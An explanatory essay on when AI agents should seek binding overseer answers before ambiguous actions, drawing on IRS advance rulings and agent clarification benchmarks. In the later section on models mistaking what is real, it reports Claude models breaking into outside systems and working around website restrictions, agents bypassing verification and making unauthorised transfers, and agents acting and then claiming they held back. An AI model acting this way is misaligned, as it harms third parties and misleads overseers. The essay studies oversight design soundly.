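# When an AI Agent Should Ask for a Binding Answer Before an Ambiguous Action

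## What an advance ruling is and how an AI agent can ask for one

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages, over many steps. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its file storage and tells it to "clear out old files to cut costs". Most of the files it finds, such as duplicate backups and abandoned drafts, are easy to judge. Then it reaches a folder of expired customer contracts that nobody has opened for years. The company's retention policy, which lists the records staff must keep and for how long, protects "customer records", but nobody has written down whether these include expired contracts. Deleting the folder is an *ambiguous action*, meaning that a reasonable reader could conclude from the agent's instructions and information either that it is allowed or that it is not.

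The agent can delete the folder and risk destroying something the company needed. It can leave the folder alone, which is safe here, but doing so whenever it was in doubt would leave much of the job undone. Or it can ask its *overseer*, the person, team or reviewing system with authority to say what the agent may do. Asking is most useful if the overseer will stand by the answer. Tax authorities have for decades given such answers, called advance rulings, to taxpayers who want to know how the law will treat a deal before they commit to it.

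*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study of AI systems that act for people, treats incomplete instructions and unclear authority as inevitable. It considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction doesn't specify which customers the agent may target or how it may market to them, so the agent has to use discretion, as a human representative would. The gap around the contracts folder seems inevitable too, since whoever typed the instruction was probably thinking about storage bills, not contracts.

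### Three ways to ask about the folder

A *clarifying question* asks what the user wants, and its answer need not commit anyone. For example, the agent might ask whether "old" means untouched for one year or for five. If the user picks five, the agent knows what the user meant. But the user may work in finance and have no say over record-keeping, so the answer doesn't settle the policy question.

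A *permission prompt* is a request to approve or refuse one proposed action, usually with a click. Here, a box shows the folder's name and buttons to allow or block the deletion. Clicking "allow" authorises the deletion, unlike picking "five years". But the box doesn't have to mention the retention policy, and the click isn't evidence that the person thought about it. If a customer sues next year and the contracts are gone, the company will find that the deletion was approved without anyone deciding whether the policy forbade it.

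*Pre-clearance* means asking the overseer, before acting, for an answer that the overseer will stand by. The agent would have to find the right overseer, perhaps the company's records manager, and explain what the folder holds, what the instruction was, how the policy reads, why its wording is unclear, and what the agent proposes to do. The records manager might reply that the policy does not protect contracts that ended more than seven years ago, so the agent may delete them. If the agent described the folder correctly, the company would not later treat the deletion as a breach by the agent or the employee who gave it the task. Such a reply is a *binding answer*, which means that if the stated conditions are met, the person who gave it may not later fault the asker for acting on it.

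All of these exchanges can end in a "yes", but they differ in who gives it, what information that person had, and what they may do about it afterwards.

### How a US letter ruling works

An *advance ruling* is a tax authority's statement, given on request, of how the law applies to a transaction that the taxpayer has not yet carried out. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls it a *letter ruling* or private letter ruling. The agency reissues its procedure for these rulings every year. The 2026 version, Rev. Proc. 2026-1, is the first item in that year's first issue of the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025). The rulings are written by units of the agency's Office of Chief Counsel, known as Associate offices, rather than by the field offices that examine tax returns.

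A company that is unsure how the law will tax a planned deal may first ask the Associate office for an informal talk, but nothing anyone says there binds the IRS. The company must request a ruling in writing, because the IRS gives no oral rulings and does not issue written rulings in response to oral requests. It sends a complete statement of the facts, its business reasons for the deal, copies of the contracts, and an analysis of how the facts bear on the question. It must cite the legal authorities that support its view, and the IRS strongly encourages it to cite those against it. It must also disclose whether it has asked about the same or a similar issue before. An officer with personal knowledge of the facts signs a declaration, under penalties of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant facts and that they are true.

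The IRS will not rule on hypothetical situations or on alternative versions of a deal. Outside a few areas of corporate tax, it also will not normally give a "comfort" ruling on a point that published law already settles. The standard fee is $43,700, which the company pays up front.

Within 21 calendar days of the request reaching the right IRS branch, a staff member contacts the company to discuss procedure. In simple enough cases, the staff member also says whether they will recommend the ruling the company wants, an adverse ruling, or no ruling. If the outlook is less than fully favourable, they tell the company whether minor changes to the deal would help, but they will not redesign it. If the request lacks essential information, the company has 21 days to supply it. If it misses that deadline, the IRS closes the file and charges a second fee to reopen it.

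The company is entitled to one conference, usually after the branch has studied the case. Someone with authority to sign the ruling attends, and the office explains its tentative decision and its reasons. No one may record the meeting word for word, and the company has no right to appeal the branch's decision to a higher official.

After the conference and before issuing the ruling, the office tells the company its conclusion orally. If the conclusion is unfavourable, the company has ten calendar days to withdraw the request; otherwise, the office issues the adverse ruling. Even if the company withdraws, the office generally sends a memorandum to the officials who would examine the company's return, and it may add its own views on the issue. It generally sends none if the company states in writing that it has abandoned the deal, or if the office had not yet formed an adverse opinion. A company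 that asks and then goes ahead anyway has therefore drawn the officials' attention to the deal, which is one reason taxpayers seldom apply.

If the company does not withdraw its request, the office issues the ruling and sends a copy, favourable or not, to the officials with power to examine the return. The company attaches its own copy when it files. The examiners check whether the return reflects the ruling, whether the company described the facts accurately, whether it carried out the deal substantially as proposed, and whether the law has changed. If they find no problem, they apply the ruling. Examiners who think the ruling is wrong must refer it back to the Associate office before acting. In the contracts case, whoever audits the agent's deletions would similarly receive the records manager's answer and the description of the folder it was based on.

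IRS staff may discuss a question by telephone, and the agency may send an information letter that points to a well-established principle without applying it to specific facts. Neither binds the agency. A closing agreement goes further than a letter ruling and is final unless someone can show fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact. A taxpayer who gets a yes over the telephone is in roughly the same position as the agent whose user said "five years," with more information but no added protection.

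### How countries differ

The International Monetary Fund's *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004) compares national systems, though its country details are now old. Many countries had written the power to rule into legislation, while Indonesia used internal guidelines, so taxpayers there could not rely on a ruling with certainty. In most countries rulings had no legal force, but the tax administration treated them as binding on itself unless the facts turned out to be different or the law changed. Taxpayers were usually free to disregard a ruling, but in Mexico it bound both sides until the law changed. According to the paper, every country limited rulings to future transactions. The IRS will now generally rule on a completed transaction as well, if the company asks before it files the relevant return.

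Advance rulings have spread since. *Introducing an Advance Tax Ruling (ATR) Regime* (Waerzeggers and Hillier, 2016) reports that taxpayers could get one in nearly every member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Japan gave no written private rulings, according to the IMF, but DDTC News, an Indonesian tax outlet, lists it among the countries with a ruling regime, so its practice has probably changed. The outlet also reports that India gave the power to rule to an authority separate from the tax collector, while in Malaysia the collector issues rulings itself. Likewise, when an AI agent asks for a ruling on the contracts folder, a company can let the manager who wants to cut the storage bill decide, or it can send the question to someone with no stake in the savings.

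Under the *Advance Tax Certainty Service* run by HMRC, Britain's tax authority, a business planning at least £1 billion of qualifying spending in the UK can get a binding clearance before its final investment decision. The business meets HMRC early on, applies in writing, and then meets HMRC again to agree on what the clearance needs to cover. HMRC aims to answer within 90 days of the formal submission. The service was scheduled to start on 1 July 2026, and *HMRC launches Advance Tax Certainty Service*, a notice from the accountants' body ACCA, confirms the launch.

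### How agents ask today

Agents already stop and ask for approval, for example through permission prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people could limit an agent better by writing rules before it started. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they had to make many decisions while the agent was working, and they approved many actions that went beyond their original request. Some of these may have been *false approvals*, meaning approvals of actions that the overseer would have refused with full information and attention. Others may have been sensible extensions of the task, and it isn't possible to tell which from the approvals alone. The paper's conclusion is that permission is partly "a commitment-design problem". A rule set to "ask" commits nobody to a decision in advance, while a *standing permission*,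 one approval that covers a described class of later actions, would settle at least some decisions before the agent starts.

Some agents have a tool for asking the user questions in the middle of a task. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a version for Java programmers of the question tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent writes a question with two to four options and describes what each implies. The user picks one or types something else, and the agent continues with the reply as context. The demonstration is a travel assistant that asks about interests, season and budget, which are purely clarifying questions. An agent could also use the tool to ask about a retention policy, but the workflow has no step for checking that the user has authority over the policy or for passing the reply to whoever reviews the deletions.

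Advice on when to ask is also mostly about the user's intent. Microsoft's *Disambiguate before acting*, a design guide, recommends setting a threshold of uncertainty above which the system asks, and warns that such questions interrupt people and can turn into endless loops. It suggests considering whether to suppress the feature when the system's confidence is extremely low. For an agent halfway through a clean-up, that would mean leaving the folder where it is.

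An agent can also submit a whole plan and wait for approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) favours something close to this, in which a person approves a defined batch of actions through an authorization server, a separate system that grants access, instead of confirming each action in the agent's own interface. It also recommends that consequential actions pass through a component outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of them. This is closer to a ruling than a series of separate confirmations, because somebody approves a described course of action and an independent record survives. However, the description may leave out something the approver needs to know. If the plan is to "delete files untouched for five years", the approver may not know that those files include customer contracts.

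Escalation hands the decision to a person. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment without asking but perhaps should not cancel an important meeting. Such an agent has to choose between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control, while allowing for slow replies. Older research on adjustable autonomy, in which systems shift decisions between machine and human, offers explicit rules for this choice that weigh the quality of a decision against delay and the burden of coordination. Mirsky and colleagues also point out that escalation does little good if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide. A records manager who receives only a folder name, for example, lacks the context.

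A company could try to avoid the questions by settling everything beforehand. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which a responsible person writes decisions into clauses, and a control mechanism applies them to each of the agent's actions before it is carried out. Unlike a records manager, the mechanism works at machine speed and even when communications are down. But the paper concedes that a clause drafted in advance can omit something that turns out to matter. Expired customer contracts are such an omission, and an answer on request can fill the gap once the agent has found it.

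An agent could use most of these channels to request pre-clearance. But the person answering needs the authority to answer, a record of the facts they relied on, and a duty to stand by the answer, and these are missing.

### What a ruling system has to balance

Advance rulings exist to give the asker certainty. The IMF's lawyers argued that this certainty can encourage investment, help taxpayers assess their own tax correctly and reduce later litigation. For the agent's company, it means that the clean-up can go ahead and the employee who started it does not carry the risk alone.

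Providing that certainty takes work. Someone has to read the contracts, or at least a fair description of them, and may have other agents waiting. Tax authorities limit this work by charging fees and refusing some requests, including those covered by *no-rule lists*, which are published lists of questions they will not rule on. A company could likewise tell its agents that nobody will answer certain questions and that they should leave those files alone.

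The asker also writes the question, and can slant it. The IRS prefers a request to contain the exact wording of the ruling the taxpayer wants, and near the end of the process it may invite the taxpayer to draft the ruling. The declaration under penalties of perjury and the pressure to disclose contrary authorities discourage slanting. No perjury law applies to an AI agent, and it may well get a different reply if it asks to "remove obsolete files" than if it asks to "permanently delete customer contracts".

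Finally, an answer can apply beyond the case that prompted it. If the agent finds a folder of supplier contracts next month, applying the records manager's earlier yes to them would save a question, but it would also extend that yes to documents the manager never considered. An IRS letter ruling applies to one taxpayer and one transaction. Other taxpayers may not rely on it, although the public can read it once the agency has removed identifying details. The IMF's lawyers favoured publication partly because it lets outsiders catch rulings that have no basis in the law. They also recorded that countries reluctant to allow private rulings objected more fundamentally that a tax administration able to bind itself would be taxing by its own decisions and not by the law. A records manager who keeps answering yes could similarly rewrite the retention policy without anyone voting to change it.

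### Whether anyone has made the comparison before

No published work appears to apply advance rulings to AI agents. The nearest legal analogies come from other areas of law. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with the written principles that some developers use to train models. One such principle favors whichever response is less risky for humanity in the long run, and readers can reasonably disagree about what that requires. Courts narrow such disagreements with canons of construction, which are conventions for reading statutes. The paper similarly gives a panel of AI judges one of 12 interpretive strategies and measures whether their verdicts on the same rule vary less. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares how precedent guides a judge with how training data guides a model.

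This work could help an agent read the retention policy more consistently, but it would not commit anyone to upholding that reading, as a ruling would. The case for pre-clearance therefore has to draw on two literatures that developed separately, on tax administration and on human oversight of agents. The comparison is weakest where taxpayers and agents differ. A taxpayer has a financial interest opposed to that of the authority it asks, pays for the answer, and asks rarely. An agent is supposed to be on its overseer's side and can ask a hundred questions in an afternoon at almost no cost to itself.

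## Which kinds of doubt an overseer's answer can settle

An overseer's answer helps when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't or has the right to decide, so the agent first has to work out what it is unsure about. If it is unsure whether "customer records" include expired contracts, it can ask the records manager, who looks after the policy and can decide the matter if the wording is unclear. If it is unsure whether the contracts in the folder have expired, it does better to open the files itself, since the manager would have to do the same and would take longer.

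### Five kinds of doubt about one folder

Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity in tax law. The precise meaning of a statute's words may be unclear. The words may be clear enough, but it may be unclear how they apply to a particular situation. Or taxpayers may not know what evidence would establish a legally relevant fact.

The contracts folder can raise all of these doubts. Whether "customer records" covers expired contracts is a question of wording. Suppose instead that the policy protects contracts with "active customers", and one customer's contract has lapsed but the customer still places orders. The agent understands the words but doesn't know whether they apply to this customer. If the policy stops protecting a contract seven years after it ends, the agent may wonder whether an end date in a file name is good enough proof, since the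 customer could have renewed.

A company that asks the IRS about a merger knows what it wants and knows that the IRS rules on federal tax. An agent told to "clear out old files" may be unsure of the goal or of whether the user, the records manager or the legal department gets to decide. The list therefore also has to include doubts about the goal and about who has authority.

Researchers who test agents have their own lists. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 clear programming problems, by removing the goal, removing technical constraints, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. These are all gaps in a request, so the user can always fill them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes eight situations in which an agent ought to refuse or ask. Five are visible before the agent acts: a missing detail, an ambiguous action,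 conflicting constraints, high stakes and insufficient tools. The other three emerge during the work, when a tool fails, pieces of evidence conflict or a new risk appears. An agent with insufficient tools isn't really in doubt, and needs a tool more than an answer, but most of the other situations roughly fit one of the five kinds of doubt.

| Kind of doubt | Question about the folder | Tax counterpart | Nearest category in tests of agents |
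|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Is the aim a smaller bill or a tidier archive? | None | Missing goal, constraint or detail; ambiguous action; conflicting constraints |
| Meaning of a rule | Do "customer records" include expired contracts? | Wording | Vague term, though in a request and not in a rule |
| Application to the case | Is a customer with a lapsed contract and recent orders "active"? | Application | None |
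| Facts | Did this contract end in 2017, or did the customer renew it? | Evidence | Conflicting evidence; tool failure |
| Authority | Can the records manager decide this, or only the legal department? | None | High stakes, loosely |

The loose match for authority comes from Liu and colleagues' comparison of their categories with a framework by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026). That framework blocks an agent's action when it finds a gap in specification, verification or authority, then routes the agent to clarification, a limited check or a handover. A sensible pairing would be to clarify a doubtful goal, check a doubtful fact, and hand over a decision that belongs to someone else.

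### Who knows more than the agent

The user nearly always knows more about the goal than the agent does, and a clarifying question is enough to find out what they want. But the user may have no preference on the point in question. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of ambiguous requests, gives its simulated user a short list of preferences. When an agent's question touches none of them, the simulated user tells the agent to use its best judgment. Similarly, someone who wants a smaller storage bill may not care whether the agent deletes old drafts or compresses them.

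An overseer may not at first know more than the agent about what a rule means. If the person who wrote the retention policy never thought about expired contracts, the manager has no answer to look up. But the manager has the right to choose a reading, so an answer they will stand by is worth more here than a well-informed guess. The IRS uses this right cautiously, and generally won't rule on an issue that it cannot readily resolve before it has published a regulation or other guidance. It may still rule if the answer seems reasonably certain. Even if the answer seems less certain, the IRS may do its best to reach one when a ruling is in the interest of tax administration. A records manager might similarly decline to settle the meaning of "customer records" for one agent while the legal department is rewriting the policy.

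When the doubt is about how a rule applies to a particular case, the agent and the manager each have part of the relevant knowledge. The agent has read the lapsed contract and seen the recent orders, while the manager knows how the company has treated such customers before. Letter rulings suit this situation well, because the taxpayer supplies the facts and the IRS applies the law to them. The manager's answer likewise depends on how accurately and completely the agent describes the case.

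The agent usually knows more about the facts than the overseer does, or could after a few minutes of looking. The exceptions are facts known only on the overseer's side, such as a renewal that a salesperson agreed to by telephone and never filed. The overseer can also settle what counts as enough evidence without knowing the fact itself. For example, the manager might tell the agent to treat a contract as expired if the customer database shows no renewal, and the agent can then check the database.

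If an agent doubts that a user has the authority to decide something and asks that user, a "yes" proves little. The IRS avoids this problem by publishing which of its eight Associate offices handles which subjects. A company could publish a similar list of who decides what, and the agent could check it before asking anyone.

### Questions the IRS refuses to answer

The IRS's refusals to rule offer a rough test of which doubts an agent should take to an overseer. In certain areas the IRS ordinarily gives no ruling "because of the factual nature of the matter involved". It doesn't explain further, but one apparent reason is that the office that writes the rulings works from the taxpayer's own statement. If it ruled on a disputed fact, it would be endorsing the taxpayer's claim without checking it. A records manager who reads only the agent's summary and confirms that the contracts have expired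 does the same thing. The agent should check the files itself and ask the manager only about facts the manager is better placed to know.

The IRS also normally refuses to issue "comfort" rulings on settled points. An agent would be requesting the equivalent if it asked its overseer a question that the retention policy answers on its second page. Here too, the agent should usually look up the answer.

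Coding agents provide some evidence for this. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents shortened bug reports and let them question a simulated user who had the full report. The user also knew which files needed changing, which the agents could have found by searching the code. Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V2 asked for those locations in about 30 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12 percent. Qwen 3 Coder tended to search the code again even after receiving the locations.

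The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions, compared with Qwen's 6.0, and obtained almost as much information, measured by how much the answers changed what the agent knew. DeepSeek-V2 often asked implementation questions so specific that the user couldn't be expected to know the answers.

The IRS can be confident that published law settles a point because its own lawyers have read that law. An agent that reads the policy and feels sure may have misread it. It could reduce this risk by recording the passage it relied on, so that a reviewer can catch a mistake, and by asking when the passage has more than one reasonable reading. The IRS refuses to issue comfort rulings, with the sensible exception that it may choose to add one when it is already ruling on another issue in the same transaction.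 An agent that is already asking the manager about contracts could also ask about invoices, even if it is fairly sure it can answer that question itself.

The IRS will not rule on frivolous positions, which have no basis in fact or law or which courts have already held groundless. Examples are the claims that wages aren't income and that income tax is voluntary. An agent might similarly argue that because the user wants to cut costs and the policy costs money to follow, the user must have meant to suspend the policy. Looking this up should lead the agent to drop the idea. Sending it to the manager would mostly create a chance of a false approval, because a busy person might click "allow" without reading the argument carefully.

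The difficulty is that the agent would be judging its own argument. The IRS can point to court decisions for many of its examples, and a company could keep a similar record of excuses it has rejected. Without such a record, an agent told never to send frivolous questions might also hold back a real objection to a badly written rule.

### Whether models notice doubt and then ask

None of this helps if the agent doesn't notice its doubt, or notices it and acts without asking. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested noticing and asking separately. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, like "Who was the president?" with no year given. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when asked the questions directly, no model sought clarification on more than about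 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

The models may have been worse at identifying ambiguity than this suggests. Most also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would have caught all the ambiguous ones. The models were also old, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and they only had to answer questions, not take actions.

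Liu and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by testing in pairs. For each of 263 tasks, they built one version the agent should carry out and another, with a single change, where it should refuse or ask. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent on average. An automatic check records whether the agent took the critical action, and another model judges its final reply.

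The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7 percent. The models carried out 81 percent of the tasks they should have carried out but held back on only 59 percent of those they shouldn't have. They were no more likely to refuse when the task would change something, such as sending an email, than when it only called for a report.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on only a third of the pairs with an ambiguous action, which are the closest to the contracts folder case, and GLM-5 had the best score at 53 percent. Conflicting evidence was harder still, with an average score of 28 percent. In one such task, the agent was supposed to confirm that a presentation's file data and a registry gave the same version before writing a briefing, but the file data gave 2024 and the registry gave 2025.

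Missing the warning sign explains only some of the failures. In tasks where the sign appeared during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already shown the model the sign. In 2.6 percent of all the runs that called for holding back, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back. These figures are limited because each model attempted each task only once and each category had fewer than 40 pairs. Refusing also counted as much as asking, so the figures show that models often fail to stop, but not how often they ask.

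Vijayvargiya and colleagues provide more direct evidence about asking itself. They gave agents either a full bug report or a shortened one, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44 percent of the shortened reports and asked needlessly for 8 percent of the full ones. When the instructions described asking as critical to success, those figures fell to 18 and 3 percent.

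Other models responded very differently to the same encouragement. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, while Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, including 93 percent of the full reports. The answers were still useful. In a separate experiment that required models to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many of the shortened problems as of the full ones. The paper concludes that instructions alone won't make models ask reliably and that they need training to do so.

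Agents may have trouble deciding when to ask partly because a single sense of uncertainty combines different doubts. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because hundreds of shirts match the request or because the user never mentioned a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report two numbers at each step, their confidence in the next action and how much the request left open. The second number ranged from 0 for fully specified to 1 for critical details missing, and the agent had to ask if it was 0.5 or above.

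Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of them. The two-number method scored about 0.28 higher on F1 than a single confidence number did. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of an agent's questions that were warranted with the share of unclear tasks on which it asked.

That is a large gain from a low base. The average F1 was about 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for the household tasks. An agent that always asked would have scored 0.67, because half the tasks were unclear. So the method improves on a single confidence number, but the results don't show that models can reliably identify which requests need a question. GPT-5.1 asked a question on only a tenth of the unclear shopping tasks. The extra self-assessment also seems to have taken some attention away from the work, since average task success fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent across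 all the tests.

Telling a newer model to ask creates other problems. Dutta and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, with no special instructions, made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation on ambiguous factual questions. When they told it to seek clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions fell to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and conversations more than doubled in length. A more careful instruction, which they refined by reviewing 600 conversations, raised the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions from 32 to 39 percent.

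Some doubts are also harder to spot than others. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write code without asking questions, it solved 89 percent of the clear problems, about 10 percent of those with a missing goal or constraint, and 7 percent of those with a vague term. The difference between the last two is small, but the paper reports the same pattern across most of the agents it tested, even though their instructions encouraged questions. A missing detail is easy to notice, whereas "clean up" reads like a complete instruction. So does "customer records", and an agent could easily miss that it is vague.

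The studies mostly concern doubts about goals and facts. They cover doubts about rules and authority much less, although pre-clearance is most valuable for doubts about rules. Liu and colleagues leave tests based on an organisation's approval procedures and compliance rules to future work. The existing results may not carry over to rules, because an agent that notices a missing shirt size may not notice that a policy can be read in two ways.

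### When a model is wrong about what is real

An agent should normally resolve factual doubt by looking at the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how this can go wrong. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

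In such a test, the goal and the rule against breaking into a stranger's computers are both clear, but the models were wrong about a fact. Their instruction conflicted with signs in their surroundings, which resembles the conflicting evidence that models handled worst in the paired tests. Investigating further was risky because probing an unknown system could itself do harm. The people running the test could inspect the network connection without touching anyone else's computers, so this factual question is worth taking to an overseer.

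If a model had asked "Is this a simulation?", a tester who didn't know about the misconfiguration would probably have repeated the original mistake and said yes, and the model would have gone ahead with more confidence than before. It would have been more useful for the model to ask for a new observation, by listing the signs that the system was real, asking someone to check the connection, and saying that it would stop until they had.

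The testers could also have settled the evidence question in advance, for example by telling the model to treat every system outside a named list of addresses as real. But they could not have given the model permission to enter another organisation's system.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A restriction is a sign that somebody may not want the action to happen. The model could have asked who had set the restriction and whether it was meant to prevent this step. Anthropic staff could have explained or lifted a restriction that Anthropic had set, but they had no authority to lift one set by the website, and in that case the model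 should have stopped.

Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their simulated tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a required verification step, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorised $500 transfer after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. A model that treats a block as an obstacle to get past may have no doubt about what to do, so an instruction to ask when unsure wouldn't apply. An instruction to stop and ask whenever it meets a block would be more likely to work, because a block is easier to recognise than a doubt. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a remedy that doesn't rely on the model recognising either.

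## When asking is worth its cost

The records manager could settle whether the policy protects expired contracts, but asking takes the manager's time and delays the work. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely the deletion is to be allowed and how much damage a wrong one would do. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this reasoning to Horvitz, whose principles for interactive systems addressed "uncertainty about a user's goals" and the use of dialogue to reduce it when the benefit justifies the burden. On this view, the value of a question is how much its answer improves the decision that follows, minus the burden of asking.

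### The decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that the action is allowed, meaning that the overseer would approve it with full information and attention. Let *g* be the gain from taking an allowed action, *L* the loss from taking a forbidden one, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. Assume for now that the overseer always answers correctly. The agent's three options are then worth, on average:

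- acting: *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- asking: *pg* − *c*, because the agent goes ahead only if the action is allowed, but pays for the question either way
- holding back: 0

Asking beats holding back when *pg* is greater than *c*, which means that *p* is greater than *c*/*g*. Asking beats acting when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, which means that *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*L*. So asking is best when

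*c*/*g* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

A yes is too unlikely to be worth asking for below this range, and likely enough above it that the agent may as well act without asking.

Suppose deleting the contracts folder would save $100 in storage fees, asking would cost $15, and the deletion has an 80 percent chance of being allowed. If the folder holds the only copies and losing protected contracts would cost the company $2,000, acting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 2,000, or −$320. Asking is worth 0.8 × 100 − 15, or $65, so the agent should ask. If there is a backup and undoing a mistake would cost only $50, acting is worth $70 and asking is still worth $65, so the agent should delete the folder without asking.

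The agent is equally unsure in both cases, and only the loss differs. Without the backup, asking is the best choice for any *p* between 0.15 and 0.9925, so even an agent that is 99 percent sure should ask. With the backup, the upper limit falls to 0.7. At 80 percent confidence, asking becomes the best choice once the loss exceeds $75, because a one-in-five chance of losing $75 has the same expected cost as asking.

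Waiting for an answer adds to the cost of asking. If the manager were on holiday and the delay raised that cost above $80, an agent without a backup should leave the folder alone. But the agent can often lose less time by working on other files while it waits.

Scoring holding back as zero is a simplification. If a privacy law required the company to delete old customer data, leaving the folder alone would also do harm.

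The same arithmetic applies to a company deciding whether to request a letter ruling. For the company, *c* includes the fee and the wait, and *L* is the extra tax and penalties it would owe if the IRS later disagreed. Companies request rulings when that loss would be huge, as in a corporate spin-off.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Overseers sometimes give the wrong answer. Let *a* be the rate of false approvals, the share of forbidden actions that the overseer approves when asked. Let *b* be the rate of wrong refusals, the share of allowed actions that the overseer turns down. Asking is then worth

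*p*(1 − *b*)*g* − (1 − *p*)*aL* − *c*.

Suppose the folder has no backup, and the manager approves every allowed deletion but also half of the forbidden ones. Asking and obeying the answer is then worth 80 − 200 − 15, or −$135. That is better than deleting the folder without asking, at −$320, but worse than leaving it alone.

False approvals do much more damage here than wrong refusals. Asking stops being worthwhile once the manager approves more than about 16 percent of forbidden deletions. But a manager who made no false approvals could wrongly refuse 80 percent of allowed deletions, and asking would still be worth $1 more than holding back.

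A careless manager also narrows the range of confidence in which an agent should ask. If the manager approves half of forbidden deletions, asking is best only when the agent is between about 92 and 98.5 percent sure that a deletion is allowed. An agent that is 80 percent sure should hold back instead, even though it has good reason to want a second opinion.

A company could easily underestimate *a* by looking at the share of approvals that are false. Suppose agents ask this manager about 100 deletions, 20 of which the policy forbids, and the manager approves the 80 allowed ones and 10 of the forbidden ones. Only 10 of the 90 approvals, or 11 percent, are false, but the manager has approved half of the forbidden deletions. *a* can also rise with the number of questions the manager has to answer.

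A binding answer doesn't remove this problem. It protects whoever relied on the approval from blame, but it doesn't bring back the contracts.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

The rule adds up gains and losses, which makes sense only if good outcomes can make up for bad ones. Suppose the agent finds 500 folders like this one, with no backups, and each has a 99.5 percent chance of being safe to delete. For each folder, acting is worth $89.50 and asking $84.50, so under the rule the agent should delete them all without asking. The chance that all 500 deletions are allowed is about 8 percent. The company can afford a few mistakes if each costs $2,000, but not if a single mistake could destroy the company.

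Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this second kind of problem mathematically. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, even one as small as a serious medical error. In their model, an agent faces a long series of situations, one per round. In each round, it either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

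The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the agent's chance. If the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause one, the regret is 1. Plaut and colleagues wanted regret to approach 0 and the agent to ask in a shrinking share of rounds as the number of rounds grows.

This can work only if an answer about one situation reveals something about others. The paper therefore assumes *local generalization*: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, if the agent in situation *x* copies what the mentor would do in situation *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

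Their first result is that, even with this assumption and a perfect mentor, in some cases any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds has a regret that approaches 1. An agent in these cases either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in any other. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Local generalization keeps the danger of each wrong guess small, but the agent makes a great many of them. For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and the constant in the assumption set to 1, a wrong guess has on average a 1-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding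 catastrophe throughout is well under 1 in 10,000.

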